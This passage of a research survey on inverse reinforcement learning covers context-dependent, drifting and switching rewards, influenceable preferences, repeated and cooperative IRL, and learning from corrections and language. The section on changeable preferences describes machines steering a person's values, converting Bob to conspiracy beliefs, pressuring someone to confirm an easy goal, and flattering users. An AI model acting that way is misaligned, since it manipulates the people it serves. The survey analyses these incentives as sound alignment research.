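where U_H is her own utility function and the sum covers all the states in her picture. If clean water is worth 1 point and the machine gives the second meaning a probability of 0.7, the safe well scores 0.7 and the infected one 0.3. The machine picks the safe well, but the 0.7 did not come from her behaviour, which fits both meanings.

De Font-Reaulx's structure of values can help the machine choose between these meanings. If the machine has learned that she wants clean water in order to stay well, it can rule out the first meaning, because illness means much the same thing before and after the discovery of germs. Her reason for having a goal can therefore show what the goal should refer to when her original concept no longer fits, but this doesn't help with things she values for their own sake.

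A machine could also keep several levels of description at once, so that it still represents a tree as an object while it learns about cells and molecules. Wentworth thinks concepts like "tree" correspond to something real, because trees form a pattern that is useful for prediction and that even an alien could recognise. Other concepts are harder to connect to a detailed description. Whether someone owes a debt, for example, depends on agreements and laws, and is hard to tell from any summary of the physical facts about the people and the paperwork.

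Some concepts refer to nothing real. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Merely believing that they are happy would not satisfy her. A machine that uses her picture of the world will make bad predictions, but her goal has no meaning in the machine's own picture, which contains no ghosts.

A commenter replying to Wentworth argues against using a general rule for matching concepts to settle such cases, because how to handle them is partly up to the person. An ideally rational person would want the machine to plan with her beliefs as well as her values, since she has no reason to trust a plan based on beliefs she rejects. She would lose nothing by this, because if she had good reason to trust the machine's evidence, her own beliefs would already lead her to accept its conclusions.

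Real people's beliefs are not reliable enough for this, so the commenter suggests using the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection. People often discover that something they cared about doesn't exist, and the machine should also learn how they would want to respond. Two women might both leave food each week for their grandmother's ghost. On learning that there are no ghosts, one might stop, while the other might carry on in her grandmother's memory. They had behaved identically until then, so a record of their visits would not show which one would want to continue.

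## What should be recovered when goals depend on context or change?

People may act differently because it is Saturday, because they are tired, or because they no longer want what they wanted last year. Their beliefs can also change while their values stay the same. For example, a woman who stops leaving food for a ghost may have stopped believing in it. Most of the methods described so far fit one fixed reward function to everything a demonstrator does, so they have to treat such differences as noise or find a compromise between them.

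### Four explanations of one record

Suppose a woman goes to the near café every morning in winter and to the far one every morning in summer. At least four explanations fit this pattern.

| Explanation | A cold morning in summer | Next winter |
|---|---|---|
| One reward that depends on the weather: she likes sitting outside when it is warm, and only the far café has a terrace | Near café | Near café |
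| Different rewards in different contexts: in term time she wants to get to work early, and in the holidays she wants company | Far café | Near café |
| A drifting reward: she has gradually gone off coffee, and the far café makes better tea | Far café | Far café |
| A reward the observer changed: the assistant on her phone kept praising the far café until she preferred it | Far café | Far café |

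Observing her through a cold spell and a second winter would distinguish most of these explanations. But drift and influence predict the same behaviour. They differ in what caused the change, and so in whether the assistant can fairly count her new contentment as a success.

A set of rewards R_c(s), one for each context c, is equivalent to a single function R(s, c), so the choice between one reward and several is partly a matter of notation. The choice matters when the demonstrator plans across contexts. A single function puts term time and holidays on one scale, so it can explain why she works late in June to keep a morning free in July. Rewards fitted separately to term time and holidays don't determine how much a unit of reward in one is worth in the other.

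An observer who ignores context infers an average preference that the person never has. Suppose the near café is 2 points better for her on the five workdays, when she is in a hurry, and the far one is 2 points better at the weekend. With β = 1, she goes to the near café on 88% of workdays and 12% of weekend mornings, or 66% of all mornings. An observer who pools the whole week infers that the near café is better by 0.68 points, which isn't true on any day. An assistant that acts on this figure leaves her 2 points worse off every Saturday and Sunday. If roadworks then make the near café 1 point worse, the assistant sends her to the far one every day, which is right at the weekend but wrong on the five workdays.

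### Rewards tied to a visible context

When the observer can see the context, it can help to select the reward. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, apply this idea to social norms. A domestic robot, for instance, should respect privacy when it enters a bathroom but needn't worry about it in the kitchen. Their method, CNIRL, separates the state s, which concerns the task, from the context c, which affects only the norms. Each norm k has its own reward function Rₖ(s), and a small neural network gives it a weight wₖ(s, c). The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule for the combined reward

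R(s, c) = Σ wₖ(s, c) Rₖ(s),

and the method fits the rewards and the network together, by making the demonstrations as probable as possible.

Keeping the context out of the state greatly reduces computation. In one test, a robot waiter crosses a 15-by-15 room to the kitchen. On the way, it should serve the nearest guest who wants something and avoid disturbing the others. If there are five guests, and each either wants service or doesn't, there are 32 contexts. Adding them to the state would give 225 × 32 = 7,200 states, and the computation for each round of planning grows with the square of that number. CNIRL instead plans over the 225 squares six times, once for the kitchen and once for each guest. By the paper's formula, this takes about 170 times less computation.

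After training on 500 simulated demonstrations, the waiter's behaviour matched the demonstrator's. In a harder task, a supply car had to work out whether a marathon runner was about to stop for a break. With five supply points, CNIRL learned to help and seldom got in the way. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method helped less often and never learned to distinguish the two situations.

CNIRL makes this saving by treating context as something the agent observes but neither predicts nor affects. A good waiter moves towards a guest whose glass is nearly empty because he expects it to need refilling soon, and CNIRL can't represent that reason. The observer also has to know beforehand what counts as context.

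### Rewards that drift or switch

An observer often can't see the relevant context. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study in which fed and unfed worms used different strategies to respond to temperature. An observer who didn't know which worms had eaten would have to infer the difference from their movements.

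Much of the work on this problem uses one set of recordings, in which mice moved freely through a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes for seven hours. Ten of the mice were short of water and could drink at one dead end, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten were not short of water.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assumed that rewards drift. Their method, DIRL, gives place s at time t the reward

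r_t(s) = Σ α_{k,t} u_k(s).

Each "goal map" u_k assigns a reward to every place, and the weight α_{k,t} sets how much that map counts at time t. Each weight changes only by a small random amount at each step. For 25 squares and 50 steps, the observer has to learn 150 numbers for two goal maps and their weights, instead of 1,250 for a separate reward at every square and step. In a simulation of that size, DIRL recovered both maps and their changing weights from 160 walks. For the thirsty mice, it found one map centred on the water and another on the way home. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also describes rewards with time-varying weights, but its method can calculate them only when the states are discrete.

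*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that goals switch suddenly. In its model, a mouse has a few possible reward functions, and a Markov chain gives the probability of moving from one to another at each step. The algorithm starts with a guess at the rewards and calculates how likely it is that each step served each goal. It then refits each reward, giving more weight to the steps that probably served it, and repeats both calculations. For the thirsty mice, a model with two goals best balanced fit and simplicity. One goal led straight to the water and the other back to the entrance.

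This method predicted the mice's moves better than DIRL, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that goals change in steps. The evidence is only moderate, because the new method also beat DIRL in their gridworld test when both used a single fixed reward, so part of its advantage comes from how it calculates rewards. DIRL also applies the same weights to every walk at any given moment, which puts it at a disadvantage if mice change goals at different times.

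A simple Markov chain has no memory, so it can't represent a mouse that grows more tired the longer it runs. Ke and colleagues let the chance of switching depend on where the mouse is, and let its rewards depend on the last few places it visited. Remembering even two places turns 127 states into 16,129. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, avoid that growth with PRISM, in which a small recurrent neural network summarises the history. The probability that step i served goal k is then

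P(k | history, aᵢ) ∝ fₖ(history) × πₖ(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where fₖ is the network's output and πₖ is the Boltzmann policy for that goal's reward.

Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a simulated agent that heads for a far corner but becomes more likely to give up and go home each time it hits a barrier. They measured error as how far plans based on the inferred rewards fell short under the true rewards. For the goal of going home, PRISM's error was 5.60, against 6.12 for the Markov-chain method and 6.74 for a single reward fitted in the same way. For the goal of reaching the corner, the single reward did slightly better than PRISM (2.06 against 2.40). A single reward can therefore describe the main goal well but miss the other one.

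### How many goals are there?

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The table shows their results on held-out data, converted into the typical probability that the model gave to the action the operator took.

| Number of goals allowed | Mice in the labyrinth | People operating the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 8% |
| 2 | 47% | 16% |
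| 3 | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 56% | 31% |
| 5 | 58% | 38% |
| 6 | 59% | 44% |

The fit keeps improving as the number of goals rises, so we can't tell from it how many goals the mice or the operators had. Sheng and colleagues chose three for the mice, because the labyrinth offers only two obvious aims (water and home) and the gains level off from the fourth goal. They chose four for the operators, because any further goals lasted too briefly to name. The scores may overstate how well the method works, because the network's input at each step included the action taken at that step, which could help it select the goal that best explains the action.

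The four goals inferred for the robot's operators were approaching or leaving an object, gripping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. An operator who moves an object from one place to another goes through several of these but wants the same thing throughout. A model with switching rewards will represent the stages of a single plan as changes of goal, because it does not include the plan itself.

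A lapse of attention can also look like a change of goal. Zhu and colleagues studied nine thirsty mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The working spout changed once a mouse was choosing well. Their method divided the behaviour into "exploitation" (86% correct), "disengaged" (64%) and "exploration" (56%), each with its own reward function, but all three could serve the same desire for water. A disengaged mouse chooses at random after an error, perhaps because it has stopped paying attention. It is unlikely to have started preferring random choices. The division is useful to neuroscientists, who want to know when the animal's strategy changes, but an assistant would be wrong to treat a tired person's carelessness as a change of values.

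DIRL, the Markov-chain method and PRISM also assume that an animal plans as if its current goal will last forever. But people often expect their goals to change. Someone who isn't hungry after a large lunch may still shop for dinner because she expects to be hungry later.

### Many people, or one person over time

The labyrinth recordings follow the same mice for hours, so an observer can see when each one heads home. Records of people rarely allow this. Steinhardt and Evans borrow econometrics' distinction between panel data, which follow the same individuals over time, and repeated cross-section data, which sample different individuals at each date. The short records that internet services hold are closer to cross-sections.

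Their example is an election poll in which Hillary Clinton's support rises by 2 percentage points after a speech. Perhaps 2% of voters switched to Clinton, or perhaps 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Similarly, if 60 out of 100 people prefer the near café in January and 62 do in June, anywhere from 2 to 78 of them could have changed their minds.

Cross-sectional data can also make sudden changes look like gradual drift. Suppose 100 people switch permanently from the near café to the far one, one person each day. A survey of different customers each day shows a smooth decline in the near café's popularity. Halfway through, an observer who fits one reward to everybody infers that people are indifferent between the cafés, though nobody has been indifferent on any day. Zhu and colleagues' results show a similar effect. Their model allows only sudden switches, but the probability that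 a mouse is "thirsty" falls gradually when they average it over 200 runs.

Steinhardt and Evans suggest that demographic information could help by revealing shifts within smaller groups, but doubt that this would be enough in general. To learn how one person's aims change, an observer needs to follow that person over time.

### Preferences that a machine can change

Even a complete record of someone's changing preferences doesn't settle which of them an assistant should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this question with an extended Markov decision process, the dynamic-reward MDP. It adds the person's "cognitive state" θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgement. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition function

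T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that the machine's action a changes both the world and the person. The problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates seeing one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each further one at +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores zero. Over ten steps, showing him a conspiracy theory every time scores −1,000 by his original preferences and +1,000 by his later ones. If each step is scored by his preferences at the time, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. A machine that maximises this total will therefore convert him.

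Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that a machine could use.

| Standard | Whose judgement of each step counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Her earlier objections to the influence don't count |
| Initial | The person at the start | It can lock in old preferences or leave her unhappy |
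| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the machine | It gives up on helping her improve on that path, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that moment, but the machine may not alter how she changes | It often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic | The person at that moment, with no planning ahead | Quick influence, such as clickbait, can still pay |
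| Privileged | One version of her that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version she could become | It often permits only inaction |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to the real-time standard. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of problems where preferences can change only once and irreversibly, a machine following this standard will always influence the person's preferences if the later preferences are easier to satisfy and the machine plans far enough ahead. Training a language model on people's comparisons of finished answers is closer to the final standard, which may help explain why such models flatter their users.

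Relying on the person's initial preferences seems safer because the machine will ignore any later preferences and so gains nothing by changing them. But if Bob is already a believer at the start, the machine will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. Following a person's initial preferences can even lead him to abandon them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. If his assistant persuades him to become one, he will hate the life, rating it at −10 points per step. A machine that follows his initial preferences will still make him a poet and keep him one.

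Reflective preferences, such as what a person would want with better information and more time to think, would fit under the privileged standard. Evans and colleagues' correction for temptation is a modest example of this standard. A machine that uses it still needs a normative assumption about which version of the person is the right one. It could also harm the actual person in pursuit of what her ideal self wants, as Derek's assistant does.

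The last standard in the table requires that

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π as judged by R_θ. Among the policies that pass, the machine picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some θ without making it worse for another. This protects Bob completely, because his original self objects to any conspiracy theory, so only inaction passes. It would equally forbid a tutor from teaching a child who hates lessons but would later be grateful for them, if the child's present reward function counts only the dislike.

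The tutor and the conspiracy theories can have exactly the same numbers in the formal model. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right standard may not be identifiable from the formal structure, and that somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate. Better inference wouldn't solve this, because they assume that the machine already knows every reward function and how the person moves between them. They note that their model has no direct way to express what a person thinks about changing her own preferences, such as being glad to be persuaded by evidence but not by flattery. Including those attitudes would separate some of the cases, although a machine could influence the attitudes too.

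### Learning a goal or steering it

*(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a related danger, that a machine may partly choose its goal rather than learn it. (The "C" refers to cooperative IRL, in which a machine helps a person who knows the reward function while the machine is still inferring it.) If the machine aims to maximise whatever reward it ends up inferring, and its actions affect the evidence, it has a reason to steer the inference towards a reward that is easy to maximise. For instance, it could pressure someone into confirming that they want something easy to provide.

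In the comments, Christiano and a user called jessicata replied that a proper Bayesian learner wouldn't do this. It treats the person's values as fixed before it acts, so by the laws of probability it can't expect any action to shift its beliefs in a predictable direction. In jessicata's example, a machine assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. The drug is worth 5 points to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't, and the machine assumes that she reports her tastes correctly 80% of the time.

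| What she says after taking the drug | Probability the machine expects | Estimated value of having given it |
|---|---|---|
| She likes it | 44% | 2.27 |
| She dislikes it | 56% | −3.57 |

The average is −1, the same as before she says anything, so the machine doesn't give her the drug. Now suppose it still interprets her words with the first model but predicts them with a second, more realistic one, in which anyone who takes heroin asks for more. It then predicts that she will say she likes it, values giving her the drug at 2.27, and does so. Jessicata and Christiano objected that nobody had proposed combining two inconsistent models in this way.

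Armstrong answered that a single bad model could have the same effect. If the machine assumes people are perfectly rational, it can explain her later craving by inferring that she likes heroin whenever someone forces it on her. He also thought that few actual proposals for learning values kept those values independent of the machine's actions.

The Bayesian reply holds for a learner with one consistent model and a target that its actions can't change. Bob's case doesn't meet the second condition, because the conspiracy theories really do change his preferences. A machine can therefore predict the change accurately and still have an incentive to cause it. Designers could restore the condition by defining the target as what Bob wanted at the start, but they would then face the problems with using initial preferences as the standard.

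### Drives, considered values or welfare

Derek's case also raises the question of what a learner should try to recover. He doesn't write, so a reward function fitted to his behaviour gives poetry little value, but his considered ambition is to be a poet. Leaving him alone is probably better for his welfare, if that means how well his life feels to him.

One candidate is the human reward function, which the philosopher Patrick Butlin examined in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). If people learn partly by reinforcement, they have reward functions in a psychological sense, which are distinct from their desires and preferences and help shape what they come to do. Butlin found some reason to think that machines aligned with these reward functions would help people lead good lives, but there is considerable uncertainty because important questions about human psychology remain open.

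IRL finds reward values that reproduce behaviour, and these may or may not correspond to anything in the brain. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared inferred reward with dopamine activity in mice that explored an arena without explicit rewards. Average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine activity in part of the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, so it accounted for only about 9% of the variation in that activity.

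The reward that drives behaviour is an appealing target because a scientist could in principle investigate it without judging anyone's opinions. However, heroin can act on the brain's reward system without making a person's life go better. Aiming for welfare instead would exclude such cases, but it requires a theory of what makes a life go well. If the theory is that people do well when they get what they want, we again have to choose among Derek's changing preferences.

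A rival view is that the machine should aim for people's considered values and do part of the philosophical work itself. Christiano's impression from a conversation is that Russell thinks people have preferences about how to deliberate. A machine could learn these and then deliberate in a way people endorse, instead of trying to infer their final views on every moral question from behaviour. Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that this would be easy, because AI tends to help first with the activities people understand best, and nobody knows how to recognise a correct answer to what we should value. Christiano thought that philosophical errors would probably do little harm in the near future and that researchers should treat them separately from the problem of controlling AI.

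A third commenter, who had worked on IRL, said that such methods aim to learn short-term, practical preferences rather than the whole of human value. That makes the target easier to specify, but it doesn't settle whether to follow earlier or later preferences. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order her a burger.

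## What evidence beyond demonstrations can settle the goal?

Most of the methods described so far rely only on watching a person, but an observer can often do more. It can see the person in new surroundings, ask her to teach, let her correct its mistakes, or listen to what she says, as when Alice told her assistant what she wanted. This extra evidence can rule out explanations that watching leaves open, but the observer then has to assume something new about how she makes mistakes.

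### More tasks and more environments

A woman who fetches a key every morning may like having the key or may only want to get through a locked door. We can find out which by leaving the door open and seeing whether she still fetches the key. Amin and colleagues turned this kind of test into a general method, repeated IRL. They assume a person has a reward function θ, covering things such as her health and manners, that stays the same across tasks, and that each task adds a reward R the machine already knows. For a car that parks itself, R might reward getting into the space, while θ penalizes the rudeness of boxing in the car behind.

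If the machine can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. Suppose every place in town is worth between −1 and 1 to her, relative to a reference place worth 0, and from any place she can stay or leave for the reference place. The far café's terrace is worth 0.3. She stays there when the machine changes nothing, so the terrace is worth at least 0. She leaves when the machine subtracts 0.5 from the reward for staying, so the terrace is worth at most 0.5. She stays when it subtracts 0.25, so the terrace is worth at least 0.25. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values. Because each demonstration shows her choice at every place, seven are enough to find all the values to within 0.01, however many places there are. Reward functions that agree in every possible task can differ only by a constant, which never affects a decision.

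This method removes the ambiguity that remains even with a perfect demonstrator, but it depends on her being perfect. If she leaves the terrace by mistake when nothing is added, the observer rules out every positive value, and her later choices push the estimate towards 0 even though they are all correct. A consistent habit is worse. If habit makes her stay as though the terrace were worth 0.3 more than it is, the search returns 0.6 instead of 0.3, just as precisely.

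Usually nobody can rearrange a person's life like this. In the other version of the problem, tasks arrive in any order, even the least helpful one. The machine proposes a policy for each, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal would lose more than ε. The machine keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains every set of weights still possible, and acts on the weights at its centre. Each mistake cuts the ellipsoid in half, and the machine draws the smallest new one around the half that remains. Amin and colleagues proved that it makes at most

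2d(d + 1) × log(4√d / ε)

mistakes, where d is the number of unknown weights, each between −1 and 1. For ten weights and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065. They also proved that no method can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to d × log(1/ε) in the worst case. If the tasks never vary, the machine may never learn θ, but it can simply copy the first demonstration.

In a more realistic version, the person shows one trajectory instead of a whole policy. She has to take over from the point where the machine went wrong, because a new demonstration from the start might never reach that point.

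The bound counts only the mistakes she notices. Amin and colleagues argue that a loss she fails to notice shouldn't count as a mistake. That seems reasonable for manners in a car park, but someone who goes to the wrong café out of habit may accept the same plan from a machine without noticing the mistake.

### Choosing where to watch

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method for choosing which environment to use next from a fixed list, such as driving simulators with different road conditions. Its demonstrator follows the causal-entropy model, so she can make random errors. The method first uses each environment on the list in turn to roughly estimate the reward. It then picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

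After the first phase, the largest loss across the listed environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the list's length. If the best plan in a new environment depends on something that none of the listed environments reveals, that environment can add an error that no number of demonstrations removes.

With 100 random mazes, a learner that actively chose which maze to see demonstrated did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes with no path to a goal. There the expert wanders at random, which shows that she has no preference among the non-goal squares. In another test, the learner had ten environments that differed unevenly from one another. After 100 demonstrations, its largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.126 with active choice, 0.196 when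 it took the environments in turn and 0.244 when it used only one. The maze result and the 0.126 come from a version that skips the first phase, which the proof requires but seems unnecessary in practice. Active choice made no difference when all the environments revealed the same things.

The paper also allows for mistaken experts, as long as a single reward function close to the true one explains what they do in every environment. The machine's extra loss is then roughly proportional to what the expert loses by her own mistakes. A steady habit of favouring the far café meets this condition because it looks just like a slightly different taste, so the machine learns the habit and does about as badly as she does. Copying her already achieves that in places she has been, but the machine can now also do it in places she hasn't.

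The guarantee doesn't cover people whose mistakes change with their surroundings. Someone who gives in to doughnuts only when she passes the shop, or who has a wrong map of one part of town, does not act on a single reward function. Observing her in more environments still helps a little. A Boltzmann model can fit almost any behaviour perfectly in one environment, but it may fail to fit her behaviour across several. The observer then at least knows that its model of her is wrong.

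### Demonstrations meant to teach

So far the demonstrator has acted as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show a robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot has been left on the heat.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game between a person and a robot. Both act and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as she acts. It does better when she does better, but it doesn't adopt her desires (a robot that sees her want coffee should not want coffee itself). This gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone adding those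 aims separately.

In one example, a woman needs office supplies. She can make two items, and the robot will then make either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51, but the robot starts by treating every split of 1 point between the two as equally likely. It assumes that she simply makes whatever is worth most.

| What she makes | Value of her items | What the robot makes | Value of its items |
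|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

If she makes two staples, the robot learns only that she prefers staples and guesses that the preference is fairly strong. Making one of each loses her 0.02 points and gains her 4.1. In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 0.446 and 0.554. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that when a robot expects an expert, the best demonstration can be one an expert would not give.

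They also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. An expert went to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A simulated teacher gave up some reward to visit other good areas too, and the robot inferred a better reward function and lost less reward when it acted alone. The teacher did best when the robot expected a moderate amount of error in the demonstrations. A robot that expected pure noise learned nothing from them, and one that expected perfection couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions with the same best path.

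Good joint plans for a human and a robot are difficult to compute. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that takes exponentially less computation and no longer requires the human to be rational. In the larger problems this method could solve, the simulated human taught, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. But a designer who drops the assumption of rationality still has to supply another account of how the human acts. The best joint plan also assumes that the human and the robot have agreed in advance how to interpret each other's actions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is unrealistic.

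### Mistaking a doer for a teacher

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) considers what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. In one example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it already knows that the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, someone who is just walking picks either with equal probability, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

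Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden, and then sees a woman walking on the pavement. If it assumes she is just walking, the probability that the grass is allowed falls to one third. If it assumes she is teaching, the probability falls to zero, and seeing her walk on the pavement again will never correct it. Treating someone who is just walking as a teacher can therefore make the robot certain of something false, while the opposite mistake makes it too cautious in its conclusions.

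Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry is general. Let U be the payoff that the person and robot share. Then

U(teacher, robot expecting a teacher) ≥ U(teacher, robot expecting a doer) ≥ U(doer, robot expecting a doer) ≥ U(doer, robot expecting a teacher).

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher, even an imperfect one, by definition does at least as well as a doer would when the robot expects a doer.

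The ordering was checked against data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed grids with tiles of three colours, each colour either safe or penalised. One group earned points only for their own path. The other group knew that a learner would see their path and that the learner's points would add to their pay. The robot had to pick the right reward function from eight. As the proof predicts, wrongly assuming that a person was teaching did more harm than wrongly assuming that they were just crossing. But the robot that assumed people were just crossing also did slightly better with those who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant.

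In simulations where teachers and doers behaved exactly as modeled, the robot that expected a teacher did better, so the problem was the model of teaching. About 30% of the people who were trying to teach fit the doer model better than the teacher model. Mixing doers in with the simulated teachers lowered that robot's accuracy to 90%, which explains only part of the gap.

A natural fix is to give the robot a model that allows for both. Such a model predicted the real teachers' moves far better but did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen in a small example with two goals and three possible actions. One model makes the recorded actions four times as probable as the other does, but it gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 under the other. (The paper's formula for 0.148 has an extra factor of 2/3.) The better predictor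 is more accurate about actions that already identify the goal and less accurate about the one action that doesn't. Predictive accuracy was also a poor guide to the right goal in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds.

### Corrections, comparisons and words

People also reveal what they want when they push a robot's arm aside, choose between two options or switch a machine off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as noisy choices. The observer has to specify the set of options C that the person chose from, and a "grounding" ψ, which translates each option into something the robot would do. The probability that she picks option c is then

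P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. This is the Boltzmann rule again. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the least committed description of someone who settles for an option that falls short of the best by a certain amount on average. The larger the shortfall, the lower β.

Some groundings are less obvious than others. Blame, for instance, may not mean that a movement was bad, because experiments show that people praise and blame according to what they expected. The last column of the table gives one way each signal could mislead an observer who used the formula unchanged.

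| What she does | Options in the model | What her choice stands for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | The two routes | The route itself | She overlooks a difference between them |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could give | The planned movement, bent smoothly to fit the push | She can't reach far enough to give the push she wants |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The robot stopping where it is | She panics at a harmless movement |
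| Blames the robot | Praise or blame | The movement she expected | She expected something impossible |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she might give | All the movements that fit the words, equally likely | She leaves out what she takes for granted |
| Leaves a carpet spotless | Every state the room could be in | Past behaviour that would leave it like that | She has been away |

Listing what a person could have said can keep a model from reading an instruction too literally. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The model can infer this because "stand still" is on the list. The list can also cause errors when it includes an option the person never considered, as it did with the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts.

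To combine several signals, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to six kinds, including ratings and descriptions. The effect of the separate β values is clearest when the signals disagree. In the café town example, the near café is better for her by 2 points under H1, and the far one is better by 1 point under H2. She walks to the far café once, but when the observer then asks, she says she prefers the near one.

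| β for her walking | β for her answers | Odds after both signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 to 1 for the far café |
| 1 | 3 | 3.4 to 1 for the near café |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.4 to 1 for the near café |

Her walk and her answer are the same in every row, so the observer's conclusion depends on which it trusts more. Their disagreement doesn't show which deserves more trust, so the observer needs the same kind of normative assumption as before, now about two signals instead of one. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is fixed. If an advertisement has wrongly persuaded her that the far café's coffee is healthier, her walks and her answers may both reflect that mistake, and the observer will count it twice.

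*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating how rational people are can make the inferred reward much less accurate. Fitting β to data from real people improved the results, even when their errors were systematic rather than random. But fitting β requires cases where the observer already knows what the person wants.

The best kind of evidence also depends on how reliable the person is. In Jeon and colleagues' gridworlds, where the simulated person never made a mistake, demonstrations narrowed down the reward fastest at first, and comparisons were better for refining it later. "The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards" found that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when people act very suboptimally, even with the same β for both. This is probably because a demonstration is a choice among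 a vast number of paths, most of them poor, while a comparison offers only two.

A person's choice of signal can itself be informative. If someone switches the robot off when they could have nudged it, the problem was probably serious. Jeon and colleagues suggest modelling the choice of signal as another noisy choice with its own β. They warn that a robot with the wrong model of the person could learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

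### Instructions at more than one level

Stated instructions are especially useful for goals at several levels, because people can say which level they mean. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the flat reward with two functions. The first, r_H(o⁻, s, o), scores the choice of option o in state s after the previous option o⁻, so it can express an order of tasks. The second, r_L(s, o, a), scores an action a taken while carrying out option o, so it can express how to do a task, such as "Stay away from the stool while you are carrying eggs."

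Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to turn written instructions into reward code. They discarded programs with errors, trained simulated agents on the rest and kept the agents that still completed the task. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote flat rewards. The table shows the share of the remaining agents that followed the instructions perfectly.

| Task | Instructions | Flat reward | Two-level reward |
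|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering rescue supplies | Finish one type before starting another; avoid hazards while carrying supplies | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Moving apples and eggs to a sink | Alternate between them; avoid a stool when handling eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Making a salad | Chop the ingredients in a given order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

Thirty people who watched videos of the agents agreed. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated adherence to the chopping order at 4.47 for the two-level reward and 1.70 for the flat one, and finishing one type of supply before starting another at 4.76 and 2.42. They saw little difference in how well the agents avoided hazards, which a flat reward can easily express.

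Part of the advantage comes from extra information. The flat reward couldn't refer to the previous subtask, although a designer could add that to the state, just as an observer can add a person's current errand. Qian and colleagues also supplied the options and gave the two-level version instructions already sorted by level. The salad task is the fairer test because a flat reward could express the chopping order there, but only one of the flat programs did so correctly. A flat reward can therefore be much harder to write even when it is sufficient in principle.

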